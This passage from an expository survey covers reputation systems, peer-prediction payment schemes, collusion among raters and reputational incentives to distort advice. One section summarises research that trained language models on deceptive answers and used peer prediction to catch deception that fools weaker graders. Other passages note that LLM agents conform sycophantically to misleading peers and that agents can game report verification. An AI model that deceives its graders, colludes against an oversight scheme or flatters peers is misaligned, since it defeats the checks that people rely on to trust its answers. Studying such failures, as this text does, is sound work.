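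An honest majority also mattered in other simulations. In Sen and Sajja's *Robustness of reputation based trust* (2002), performance declined gradually as liars were added, until they became the majority. Elaborate statistics seem to matter less. *Indirect trust is simple to establish* tested a weighted average that updates each advisor's weight from its most recent predictions, and this method was competitive with TRAVOS on average.

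### Tests since 2025

The tipping point remains in the newer work. In the simulations of *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, honest agents scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, while slanderers gave honest agents 0. The slanderers caused almost no false positives while they were a small minority, but the false positive rate climbed to nearly 100% as they approached half.

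Results on real ratings are more encouraging. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) replayed 202,315 ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. A plain majority vote matched the platform's decision 99.1% of the time, and a protocol that gave reliable raters more weight matched it 98.9% of the time. The protocol did better than the majority vote on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% to 98.0%, a difference of three notes out of 198) and worse on notes with more than 200 (95.0% to 98.2%). Because the platform made its decisions from these same users' ratings, the test measures agreement with Community Notes, not whether either method found the truth.

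*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the platform's filter for unhelpful raters. The filter removed almost all the bad raters up to a critical threshold, then broke down. When the bad raters coordinated, most of those it removed were honest, even when it caught a good portion of the bad ones.

Language models working in groups have the same problem, since each must decide which of the others to believe. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that models tend to conform to misleading peers, partly from sycophancy and partly because they are bad at judging reliability. Their remedy is to show each model how its peers performed in earlier interactions. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each agent a credibility score based on earlier rounds and uses the scores to combine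 the agents' answers. *MiniRep* (2026) updates an agent's score after each task by adding 85% of the old score to 15% of the latest feedback. At that rate, an agent with a perfect score that starts failing every task drops below 0.5 after five failures.

All three methods judge advice by later outcomes, so they suit tasks whose answers somebody can check. When checking is possible but takes a lot of resources, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses reporters' reputations to choose which reports to verify. Agents can exploit this by mixing true and false reports. When a valid report raised reputation as much as a false one lowered it, an agent could file two false reports for every valid one and keep a positive reputation indefinitely.

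### Why honest advice gets flagged

Advisors and buyers have different tastes, and Teacy and colleagues noted that a seller may also put more effort into a customer it values. If b3 is a large customer and b2 a small one, b3's praise is honest but useless to b2. TRAVOS will rightly learn to discount b3's advice, because a buyer only needs to know whether advice predicts its own experience. Penalizing b3 needs a stronger justification than discounting its advice, since b3 has done nothing wrong.

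Honest advice can also look dishonest when a seller changes. If b3 praises a seller that was good in March and b2 buys from it in June, after it has started cheating, b3 looks like an accomplice. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, TRAVOS's performance fell almost to chance when sellers started honest and turned dishonest once. The mixture continued to perform well because it compares only ratings from the same period, but this leaves it with fewer ratings to compare.

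Bad luck is a third cause. Suppose b2 judges advisors by a single purchase from the seller that delivers 90% of the time. An honest advisor who recommended the seller has a 10% chance of being flagged, so q = 0.10, and a liar who warned against it has a 90% chance of being caught. If b2 instead judges by the majority result of five purchases, q falls to 0.009 and p rises to 0.991. For a mediocre seller that delivers 60% of the time, five purchases lower q only from 0.40 to 0.32. Reports of "good" or "bad" don't suit such a seller, and an advisor who could state a probability would be easier to judge fairly.

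The majority filter can reject an honest advisor who has had only good experiences, because the advisor has too little data. Zhang and colleagues describe a seller with 500 good ratings and no bad ones, whose combined score is 0.998. The plausible range for an honest buyer with three good purchases ends at 0.9975, just below the seller's score, so the filter flags the buyer as dishonest even though the buyer agrees with everyone else. In their simulation, this error became more common as buyers gave more ratings, even though all of those ratings could be fair.

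False flags matter most when lies are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are dishonest, and the test flags dishonest reports with probability p = 0.9 and honest ones with probability q = 0.1. It flags 45 dishonest reports and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of the flagged reports are honest. Lowering q to 0.01 would cut the number of honest reports flagged to about ten. Raising p to 1 would catch five more dishonest reports but leave all 95 false flags.

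## Scoring advice against other advisors' reports

Sometimes nobody can check a report. For example, there is no record of whether a plumber was polite, and only the people who met him know. The operator of a reputation system can then compare b3's report only with other buyers' reports.

Paying b3 a flat amount when its report matches another buyer's can reward lying. Suppose a good seller satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%, and s4 is equally likely to be either. If b3 buys from s4 and is dissatisfied, it should lower its estimate that s4 is good from 50% to 21%, and its estimate that the next buyer will be satisfied from 65% to 54%. Since b3 still expects the next buyer to be satisfied more often than not, it is more likely to match that buyer's honest report, and be paid, if it falsely says it was satisfied.

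### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues solved this problem with a method they called peer prediction. It works in four steps:

1. b3 reports "satisfied" or "unsatisfied".
2. The operator turns this into a forecast of what a second buyer, b7, will report. If b3 says "satisfied", the chance that b7 will say the same is 0.71. If b3 says "unsatisfied", the chance that b7 will say "satisfied" is 0.54.
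3. b7 reports without having seen b3's report.
4. The operator scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule and pays b3 the score.

b3 doesn't have to calculate anything. It only has to trust that the operator will do the sums correctly.

The quadratic rule works here. Halving its score and adding one half keeps the payments positive and simplifies the formula to 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the forecast gave to b7's actual report. If b7 reports honestly, b3 can expect the following:

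| b3's report | Paid if b7 is satisfied | Paid if b7 is unsatisfied | Expected payment if b3 was satisfied | Expected payment if b3 was unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.795 | 0.720 |
| "Unsatisfied" | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.764 | 0.751 |

Satisfied and unsatisfied buyers both do better by reporting their experience honestly. The same is true of b7, so honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. The argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule, as long as different experiences lead to different forecasts about the next buyer. Miller and colleagues proved that this condition fails only by coincidence.

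The incentive is weak, though. In both cases a lie costs b3 only 0.031, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. To outweigh a $1 bribe, the operator would have to multiply the payments by 32. The gap also narrows as buyers learn about the seller. If they were already 95% sure that s4 was good, a lie would cost only 0.003. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, noted that a false report also changes a seller's reputation less once buyers know more, so the gain from lying falls too. Whether the gain or the cost falls faster depends on the case. They suggested that the operator stop collecting reports once beliefs are precise enough.

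The method also assumes that the operator and the buyers agree on how common good sellers are and how often each kind of seller satisfies buyers. A site with a long history can estimate both. The seller's quality must stay the same between b3's purchase and b7's, and b3 must have no private information about b7. Miller and colleagues described an economist on a review panel who also knows what computer scientists like. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, she may shift it towards what she expects the next reviewer to say. They suggested asking about each relevant dimension separately, so that she can honestly report both her own opinion and what she thinks computer scientists would like.

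When buyers report one after another, the operator can score each report against the next. But the last buyer has no later report to be scored against, and so no reason to be honest, which undermines the incentive of the buyer before, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by putting the last few buyers in a ring. With ten buyers, the operator scores the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and reveals none of the three reports until it has them all.

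### Why lying together pays more

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is every buyer saying "satisfied" whatever happened. In that case the outcome forecast at 0.71 always occurs, and each buyer gets 0.92. An unsatisfied buyer who alone told the truth would get 0.78. The average payment when everyone is honest is also 0.78, so the operator pays more for reports that contain no information than for honest ones.

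Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Jurca and Faltings explained why, in any scheme that compares one yes-or-no report with one other, buyers can earn more by all giving the same answer than by being honest. For honesty to be an equilibrium, "satisfied" must pay more than "unsatisfied" when the other buyer says "satisfied", and the reverse must hold when the other buyer says "unsatisfied". So if everyone gives the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs. An honest buyer's average payment mixes the payments for matching and mismatching reports, so it is lower than the larger of the two matching payments, which every buyer would get if they all gave the corresponding answer.

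Miller and colleagues proposed some defences against collusion. The operator can choose the second buyer at random after the reports are in, and can look for suspicious patterns and send an outside expert to check. It can also balance the payments by charging each buyer another buyer's score. If everyone says "satisfied", they all net zero, the same as honest buyers do on average. This removes the profit from lying together, but lying is still an equilibrium, and it takes less effort than reporting honestly.

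### Cheaper payments

Jurca and Faltings's 2006 paper computes the smallest payments that make honesty more profitable than any lie by a margin the operator chooses. It does this with a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which an ordinary laptop of the time solved in under half a second with up to 16 possible ratings.

In their example, a plumber's client could gain 6% of the price by falsely complaining or 2% by falsely praising, and filing a report cost her 1%. The cheapest payments averaged 7% of the price, while payments based on standard scoring rules averaged 17 to 22%. In 2,000 randomly generated cases, scoring rules also cost two to three times as much.

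Much of the saving comes from removing money that b3 would receive whatever it reported. In the s4 example, b3 gets at least 0.78 under the quadratic rule whenever b7 is satisfied, so that 0.78 gives it no reason to be honest. The cheapest scheme pays only for matching reports, and pays more for the rarer match.

Comparing b3's report with several others lowers the cost further. With three comparison reports, the cheapest scheme pays b3 only if all three match b3's report. In the plumber example, this reduced the average payment from 7% to 5.2% of the price. The operator can also discard some reports that look false and would have been profitable lies, while still paying for them. Using three extra reports for this and accepting up to a 2% chance of discarding a useful one reduced the average payment to 2% of the price.

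These schemes assume that buyers care only about their average payment and that they all start with the same beliefs. They also make collusion more attractive. The table shows payments for reports about s4. I scaled each scheme so that a lie costs a buyer at least $1 on average.

| Scheme | Average if all are honest | Each gets if all say "satisfied" | Each gets if all say "unsatisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
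| Quadratic rule, one comparison, lowest payment set to zero | $9.25 | $13.69 | $7.09 |
| Cheapest, one comparison | $3.13 | $4.28 | $7.09 |
| Cheapest, three comparisons | $1.86 | $4.27 | $14.21 |
| Collusion-resistant, three comparisons | $3.73 | About $0 | About $0 |

Under the cheapest scheme with three comparisons, four buyers who agree to complain about every seller earn more than seven times as much as four honest buyers.

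### Payments that resist collusion

Jurca and Faltings open *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* with a similar example, in which a site pays a plumber's client $1.54 if she and another client both praise him and $2.62 if both complain. Honest clients would average about $1.40, so clients would earn more if they all praised him or all complained, whatever their experience.

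Their solution relies on honest reports rarely being unanimous, since even a very good seller sometimes disappoints. The scheme compares b3's report with three others and pays b3 if exactly two of them agree with it. In the example of s4, this payment is $10.25 for "satisfied" and $13.23 for "unsatisfied". b3 earns nothing if all three agree with it and a tiny reward if none do. If everyone else says "satisfied", b3 now does better by saying "unsatisfied", so the uniform answer is no longer an equilibrium. The scheme needs at least four buyers, because with fewer the operator can't reward near-agreement on both answers without also rewarding unanimity.

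Colluders can get around this by taking different roles. If three buyers always say "satisfied" and the fourth always says "unsatisfied", the three get $10.25 each. The fourth gets only the tiny reward for dissenting, but would get nothing by joining them. Jurca and Faltings therefore moved the tiny reward from dissent to unanimity. The fourth buyer then prefers to join the others, and they all earn almost nothing. This version has three equilibria, honesty and the two uniform answers, and honesty pays far more than the other two.

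The scheme still fails if the four buyers can share money. The three who say "satisfied" earn $30.76 together, enough to give each of the four $7.69, about twice the honest average. Jurca and Faltings showed that no scheme can work if all the buyers collude and can pay one another. No scheme can make honesty strictly better if buyers compare experiences before reporting, because a buyer who knows what the others will report gives whichever answer pays more.

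Collusion is easier to prevent when some buyers are honest. In 5,000 random cases where colluders couldn't share money, it cost almost nothing extra to make honesty a colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders did, as long as less than a third of the buyers colluded. Beyond that the cost rose exponentially, and no such scheme exists when more than half collude. One person with many fake accounts can share money among them, but suitable payments still exist if at least one report comes from an honest outsider. They become very expensive once the fake accounts outnumber the honest ones.

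All these results assume that the operator knows roughly how many buyers might collude and that the rest report honestly on principle, even though the scheme sometimes pays liars more.

### Trusted reports

An operator can also buy some honest reports, for instance by sending an inspector to shop at s4. In *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings calculated how often an operator would have to score buyers against such trusted reports to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. With two kinds of seller and observations that were wrong 10% of the time, it would have to do so 60 to 80% of the time, depending on what buyers already believed. For s4 under the quadratic rule, "everyone says satisfied" stops being an equilibrium once the chance of being scored against a trusted report exceeds 81%.

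The operator can make this affordable by scoring many buyers against the same trusted report. If it scores 100 buyers at a time, it needs fewer than one inspection per 100 reports. The inspector's single visit would reveal little about s4, since even a good seller disappoints 15% of buyers, but it can make 100 other reports honest. However, the operator has to hold back the scores until all 100 reports are in, and by then the seller may have changed. The method also assumes that the inspector is honest and that s4 doesn't recognise him.

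### Using several sellers at once

The schemes so far score reports on one seller at a time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced judgement elicitation with endogenous proficiency*, used the fact that most raters judge several things. Suppose b3 and b7 have both bought from s4, and each has also bought from a seller the other hasn't tried. The rule gives b3 a point if the two agree about s4 and takes away a point if their reports on those other two sellers match. Agreement about different sellers can only come from habit or luck, so the rule subtracts it.

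If both advisors are honest, they agree about s4 62.5% of the time and about unrelated sellers 54.5% of the time, so b3 earns 0.08 points on average. If both always say "satisfied", they always agree about s4 and about unrelated sellers, so b3 gains one point, loses one point and earns nothing. The operator doesn't need to know how common good sellers are or how often they satisfy buyers.

The rule assumes that ratings have two values, that two buyers from the same seller are more likely than chance to agree, that nobody knows of any differences between the sellers in advance, and that b3 uses the same strategy for all its reports. Advisors would also earn 0.08 if they all reversed their reports, although that would take an unusual kind of collusion. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to ratings with more than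 two values. Its rule rewards any pair of ratings that tend to occur together, such as four stars and five stars, and the operator can learn these pairs from the reports. Under this rule, honest reports earn strictly more than answering without looking, and at least as much as any other strategy.

Advisors could also rank sellers instead of rating them. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) scores each advisor against one randomly chosen peer by counting the pairs of items that both put in the same order. Yu proved that honest ranking is the best response to honest peers in a broad class of statistical models, in which people's rankings are noisy versions of a common order. Buyers with opposite tastes would not fit these models.

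### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to a problem in AI training. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, but a weak grader is easy to fool. Qiu and colleagues used the weak model as a forecaster instead. Several models answer each question. The weak model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what other models will say, and the procedure never uses the correct answer.

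Researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Having a model grade answers directly worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

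The other experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Graders did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on witnesses, so a misleading witness does more damage and gets a lower score.

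The pattern wasn't perfectly regular. In direct comparisons between honest and deceptive versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, a 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest version the higher score 78.5% of the time, while a 3-billion-parameter expert did so only 44% of the time.

The scores also correlated much better with performance across subjects than with the correctness of single answers. Their correlation with accuracy across fields was 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the best correlation with correctness was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter grader.

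Collusion remains a problem. In the training experiment, three of the four models that wrote answers were honest. Qiu and colleagues also varied this mix. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models usually scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In separate tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, peer prediction still did better as the gap in size grew, so it doesn't simply reward resemblance to the majority.

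Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models share prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the groups of models and experts are large and varied enough. But the proof that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty assumes that the experts adapt. If everyone always said "satisfied" about s4, an expert that had learned to expect this would give no reward for predicting it. An expert that never learned would give each liar 0.09, while honest buyers would average 0.015. The training experiment used a fixed expert, so that part of the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

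### Paying in reputation or weight

Reputation systems are more likely to reward advisors with points than with money. An operator can create points for free and take them away without anyone's consent. Advisors can't easily transfer points to each other, which makes it harder for colluders to compensate the one who loses out. Points can also make fake accounts less useful. Jurca and Faltings mention the news site Slashdot, where ten accounts with bad karma are worth less than one with good karma.

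But apart from Yu's, the proofs above assume that each extra point is worth the same to the advisor, which is often not true of reputation. In Gaur and colleagues' model, b2 regularly consults advisors whose reputation is at least 0.38, so a small gain matters a great deal to an advisor at 0.37 and very little to one at 0.60. Suppose b3 was unsatisfied with s4 and needs a score of at least 0.80 under the quadratic rule for b2 to consult it regularly. An honest report can earn at most 0.78, while saying "satisfied" earns 0.92 with probability 0.54. b3 should therefore lie, although honesty has the higher average score.

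To rule this out, honest reports would have to be at least as likely as any lie to reach any given score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found that no existing peer-prediction method naturally guarantees this without strong assumptions, and introduced one that does when reports have only two values. Yu proved the same property for the ranking method.

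Miller and colleagues suggested an older solution for advisors who dislike risk: paying them in lottery tickets. A reputation system could do this by treating an advisor's score as its probability of receiving a fixed promotion. The unsatisfied b3 would then have a 75.1% chance of promotion on average if it reported honestly and 72.0% if it lied. The operator could also average b3's score over many other buyers, which would reduce the luck but wouldn't remove the uncertainty about what kind of seller s4 is.

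Points can also mislead people who treat them as a measure of the advisor. An honest buyer who was satisfied with s4 expects a score of 0.795, and one who wasn't expects 0.751, so advisors who have had bad luck look slightly worse. The choice of seller matters more. If buyers are already 95% sure that s4 is good, honest reports about it average 0.86 instead of 0.78. An advisor could therefore raise its reputation by reviewing only well-known sellers, where nobody needs advice. The operator can correct for this by subtracting the average score it expected for that seller before seeing b3's report. This doesn't change b3's incentive to be honest, because b3 can't affect the amount subtracted.

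## What a good name as an advisor is worth, and when it rewards the truth

An advisor with a good reputation has something to lose. Whether that keeps the advisor honest depends on how the loss compares with the gain from lying, and on whether honest reports build the reputation better than dishonest ones, which they often don't.

### How large a lie the threat deters

The simplest threat is exclusion. Suppose buyers consult advisor b3 once per round, and its standing is worth v to it each round. The system tests every report, flags a lie with probability p and an honest report with probability q, and drops a flagged advisor for good. b3 values a gain in the next round at d times the same gain now, where the discount factor d is below 1 and also allows for the chance that there won't be a next round.

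For an honest advisor, a place on the list is worth

V = v / (1 − d(1 − q))

because it collects v now and has a 1 − q chance of still holding its place in the next round. If b3 lies once, its chance of keeping the place falls from 1 − q to 1 − p. Honesty therefore pays when

gain from the lie < d(p − q)V

The same limit applies to an advisor that plans to lie in every round. The table shows the limit when v = 1 and d = 0.96.

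| Catch rate p | False-flag rate q | V | Largest lie deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 11.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

If the test never flags an honest report, the threat deters any lie worth less than 12 rounds of good standing, even though the test misses half the lies. A false-flag rate of 0.1 lowers that limit to 2.8 rounds. The gap between p and q shrinks by only a fifth, but V falls by about 70% because an honest advisor now expects to lose its place after about ten reports. At that false-flag rate, even a test that caught every lie would deter less than the original test.

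A better test of the advice raises p and lowers q, so it deters more valuable lies. For a seller that delivers 90% of the time, judging advisors by a single purchase gives p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, which deters lies worth up to 5.6. Judging them by the majority result of five purchases gives p = 0.991 and q = 0.009, which raises the limit to 19.4. For a seller that delivers 60% of the time, a single purchase deters only lies worth less than 0.5, so the threat has little effect.

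Exclusion also does little to advisors whom buyers seldom consult. If buyers ask b3 only every tenth round, d between one report and the next falls to 0.96¹⁰, or 0.66. The limit is then about 1, even with p = 0.5 and no false flags.

The limit applies to each lie separately, so b3 can report honestly on small matters and wait for a lie that is worth more. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how people become credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and when they gain by exploiting that credibility. An advisor about to leave the market has no future standing to protect, and one that can return under a new name has less to protect than V suggests. If b3 could regain its old standing after ten rounds, the limit of 12 would fall to 4.

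### Where the value comes from

All these limits are multiples of v, which may be close to zero, since an honest advisor gains nothing just because buyers listen to it. Someone therefore has to reward advisors for having a good name.

In *Design of a Mechanism for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces*, Zhang and Cohen rely on sellers to reward buyers who have a good reputation as advisors. A central server keeps a list of each buyer's "neighbours", the other buyers that buyer trusts most as advisors. A buyer's reputation is the number of lists it appears on, divided by a constant and capped at 1. Sellers bid for each sale. They can offer a better deal to a buyer with a high reputation, and have reason to, because many other buyers will see that buyer's rating of the seller.

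In Zhang and Cohen's example, six buyers have three neighbours each. B5 and B6 appear on five lists each, B2 on one and B1 on none. A seller offers all of them the same product on different terms:

| Buyers | Warranty | Delivery | Price | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5, B6 | 3 years | 1 day | 3 | 7 |
| B3, B4 | 2 years | 3 days | 4 | 1 |
| B1, B2 | 1 year | 7 days | 5 | −2 |

B1 is better off buying nothing than losing 2, so a top reputation is worth at most 7 more per purchase than a bad one. That would be a large v, but Zhang and Cohen chose the offers for illustration.

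Zhang and Cohen's simulation found a smaller reward for honesty. It ran for 20 days with 100 buyers and 10 sellers, and half the buyers gave unfair ratings 10 to 50% of the time. The server gave each buyer five random neighbours at the start and updated the neighbour lists daily. Because the first neighbours were random, a buyer who lied could have a higher reputation than one who didn't for about the first 11 days. By about day 14, buyers who lied less appeared on more lists. They also made more profit, but Zhang and Cohen described the difference as fairly small, which they attributed to each buyer making at most 20 purchases. Buyers who bought more also had higher reputations, so part of the reward was for buying more rather than for honesty.

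Sellers did better when they considered buyers' reputations, which suggests they would offer the discounts voluntarily. But a seller who knows which buyers others listen to can treat those buyers well and cheat the rest. The influential buyers would then honestly report that the seller keeps its promises, and the buyers who trusted them would be cheated. Zhang and Cohen's simulated sellers cheated a fixed percentage of the time, so the simulation didn't test this strategy.

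An advisor can also earn advice. In the scheme of Abdel Wahab and colleagues, every agent starts with the same number of questions it may ask each other agent. At regular intervals, agent x's allowance of questions to agent s grows by

E + (E × credibility, rounded up) + 1

where E is the number of s's questions that x has answered, and credibility is s's estimate of x's credibility, from 0 to 1. If x has answered ten questions, it gets 21 more of its own with a credibility of 1, 16 with a credibility of 0.5, and 11 with a credibility of 0. More than half the reward is for answering at all. Abdel Wahab and colleagues wanted agents that never answer to lose the ability to ask, but the formula as printed gives even a silent agent one new question each time. The reward is also worth nothing to an advisor that has no questions.

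A third source of value is how sellers treat a customer known to complain truthfully. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) uses the example of a pizza service. A delivered pizza costs 1, the same pizza at a restaurant costs 1.2, and a hot pizza is worth 2 to the customer. Sending a courier at once costs the service 0.8 and gets the pizza there on time 99% of the time. If the pizza is late, the service can admit it and refund the customer. If it doesn't, she can file a complaint, which damages the service's reputation but costs her a fine of 0.01.

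If the service expects her to keep quiet, it can save money by delivering a cold pizza now and then. She will tolerate this as long as she does no worse than at the restaurant, where her profit is 0.8 per meal. Jurca and Faltings calculated that up to 10% of the recorded reports could then be false, all from customers who got a cold pizza and didn't report it.

A customer who complains every time she is cheated can stop the cheating, despite the fine. Even if the service doesn't believe she is honest by nature, after enough complaints it will expect another one, and cheating her will no longer be profitable. In an example with about 20 orders per customer and a loss of 2.5 to the service for each complaint, a service that initially believes 20% of customers always report honestly will send her at most three cold pizzas. If it believes 40% do, it will send at most one. Above 40%, the share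 of false reports falls almost to zero even in the worst case. Each honest customer also makes the service more inclined to believe that the next one is honest.

Once the service stops cheating her, the customer's profit is 0.99 per order, so her reputation for honesty is worth up to 0.19 per order compared with the restaurant. With d = 0.95, p = 0.5 and no false flags, a reputation worth that much would deter only lies worth less than 1.8, or not quite two pizzas. Her reputation also protects her only if the seller knows who complained and will see her again, so it would not help on an anonymous review site or in a market where b2 buys from s4 once.

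Jurca and Faltings argued that the threat of losing future business keeps sellers honest only if trusted sellers earn a high enough margin on that business. Otherwise, they will take the chance to cheat today. Likewise, an advisor's gain from good standing has to outweigh the effort of advising.

### Advisors who want to look accurate

A large v doesn't ensure honest advice if honest reports can damage an advisor's reputation. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that this can happen even when the advisor has no ally or rival and the buyer eventually learns the outcome. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that cost nothing to send.

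The simplest case has two possible outcomes. Suppose s4's next delivery will be either good or bad, and b3 has a private impression of which. An advisor with ability t, between 0 and 1, has the right impression with probability (1 + t)/2, so an advisor with ability 0 is guessing and one with ability 1 is always right. b3 doesn't know its own ability. The buyer compares b3's report with the delivery, and thinks better of b3 if the report was right and worse if it was wrong. b3 therefore does best by reporting whichever outcome it thinks is more likely.

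That may not be the outcome its own impression suggests. Suppose the average ability is 0.4, so that impressions are right 70% of the time, and everyone already believes that s4 has an 80% chance of delivering. Out of 100 deliveries, 80 will be good and 20 bad. b3 will get a bad impression of 24 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones. Even after a bad impression, the chance of a good delivery is 24/38, or 63%, so if b3 warns the buyer, it will probably be wrong.

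Suppose half of all advisors have ability 0 and half have ability 0.8. If the buyer assumes b3 is honest, a correct report raises b3's reputation, the probability that it is one of the able advisors, from 0.50 to 0.64, and an incorrect report lowers it to 0.17. After a bad impression, b3 can expect a reputation of 0.47 if it says "good" and 0.34 if it says "bad".

A buyer who understands this will realise that b3 would praise s4 regardless of its own impression. The buyer therefore learns nothing from the praise about s4 or b3. The buyer's estimate of s4 stays at 80%, whereas an honest report would have moved it to either 63% or 90%.

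Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that, in the two-outcome case, honesty is an equilibrium only if the shared belief before the report lies between (1 − E[t])/2 and (1 + E[t])/2, where E[t] is the average ability. With E[t] = 0.4, the range is 0.3 to 0.7, because an impression that is right 70% of the time can't outweigh a belief stronger than 70%.

| Shared belief that s4 will deliver | Belief after a bad impression | Report that is more likely to be right |
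|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | "Bad" |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | "Bad" |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | "Good" |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | "Good" |

More able advisors can be honest over a wider range. If the average ability were 0.8, honesty would be an equilibrium between 0.1 and 0.9. But advisors of modest ability have reason to suppress warnings about well-regarded sellers, which are probably the most useful kind.

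Honesty isn't guaranteed inside the range either. There is always an equilibrium in which reports carry no information and buyers ignore them. At a shared belief of 0.6, there is also an equilibrium in which an advisor with a bad impression reports it only two thirds of the time.

Most advisors' impressions are more detailed than "good" or "bad", and this makes full honesty harder to sustain. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that with a continuous range of signals, advisors who want to look accurate can't report all of them truthfully in equilibrium, except in special cases. Suppose an advisor estimates a quantity that most people expect to be near some average value, and the buyer takes its reports at face value. The advisor will shade its report towards that average, because the buyer is likely to take an extreme report as a sign of poor information. In equilibrium, buyers allow for this shading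 and aren't misled on average, but the advisor can convey only something coarse, such as whether its estimate is above or below the average.

Able advisors tend to hold stronger opinions, so advisors who know their own ability may exaggerate to look able if buyers expect them to state their own beliefs. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, these advisors always convey some information, because the best of them are confident enough to contradict the common view.

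In the model, competition between advisors changes nothing as long as each advisor's errors are independent of the others' and its rewards depend in a simple way on all the advisors' abilities. The result doesn't cover markets where buyers consult only the advisor with the highest estimated ability, and many reputation systems with a ranked list are close to this.

Ottaviani and Sørensen noted that explicit payments could restore honesty. For example, a proper scoring rule would give b3 its best expected score for saying that s4 has a 63% chance of delivering. But the problem returns if buyers also use the scores to judge advisors' ability and b3 cares more about that judgment than about the points. A larger v therefore makes b3 harder to bribe but also less willing to give a warning that will probably turn out to be wrong.

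### A laboratory test

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this theory with 94 participants, each of whom acted as either a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds. In each round a computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. Every ball had a shell and a core, each either blue or orange. In the informative urn the shell and core always matched, while in the uninformative urn the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter saw only the shell and had to tell the evaluator its colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more the higher this estimate was.

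In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80% were. Reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue, and they had to choose whether to do so before seeing the ball. After an orange shell, the probability of a blue core was 33% in the 60% rounds and 57% in the 80% rounds. Honesty was therefore an equilibrium in the 60% rounds, but not in the 80% rounds, where the only equilibrium was to say "blue" every time.

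After some experience with the game, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% of the time in the 80% rounds. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but both figures were surprising. Honesty should have disappeared in the 80% rounds, since lying raised the evaluator's estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. In the 60% rounds, honesty did about 2 points better than lying, yet about half the plans were dishonest.

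The averages combine several types of reporter. About 41% lied most of the time in both kinds of round, 15% switched from honesty to lying as the theory predicts, and 30% were mostly honest in both. Meloso and colleagues suggested that the mostly honest reporters disliked lying or valued telling the truth for its own sake. So a reputation system that gives advisors a reason to distort their reports may still get honest reports from a substantial minority, though honesty leaves those advisors worse off.

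The evaluators made a different mistake in the 80% rounds, giving more credit for accuracy and more blame for inaccuracy when they should have given less of both. Reporters were lying more often in those rounds, so a "blue" report was weaker evidence about the urn. After a "blue" report and an orange core, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, when the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. Meloso and colleagues showed that evaluators would behave this way if they took accurate reports to be honest and inaccurate ones to be lies. If buyers make the same mistake, honest advisors will be falsely flagged when they turn out to be wrong.

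Two further groups, 95 people in all, reported to computerised evaluators. One kind treated every report as true. This raised the share of honest plans in the 60% rounds by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, but made no significant difference in the 80% rounds. The other kind started with no fixed assumption about the reports and adjusted with experience, and reporters treated it much as they treated human evaluators. In the 60% rounds, many reporters seem to have been willing to tell the truth if they could count on the evaluator to believe them.

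### Advisors who want to look unbiased

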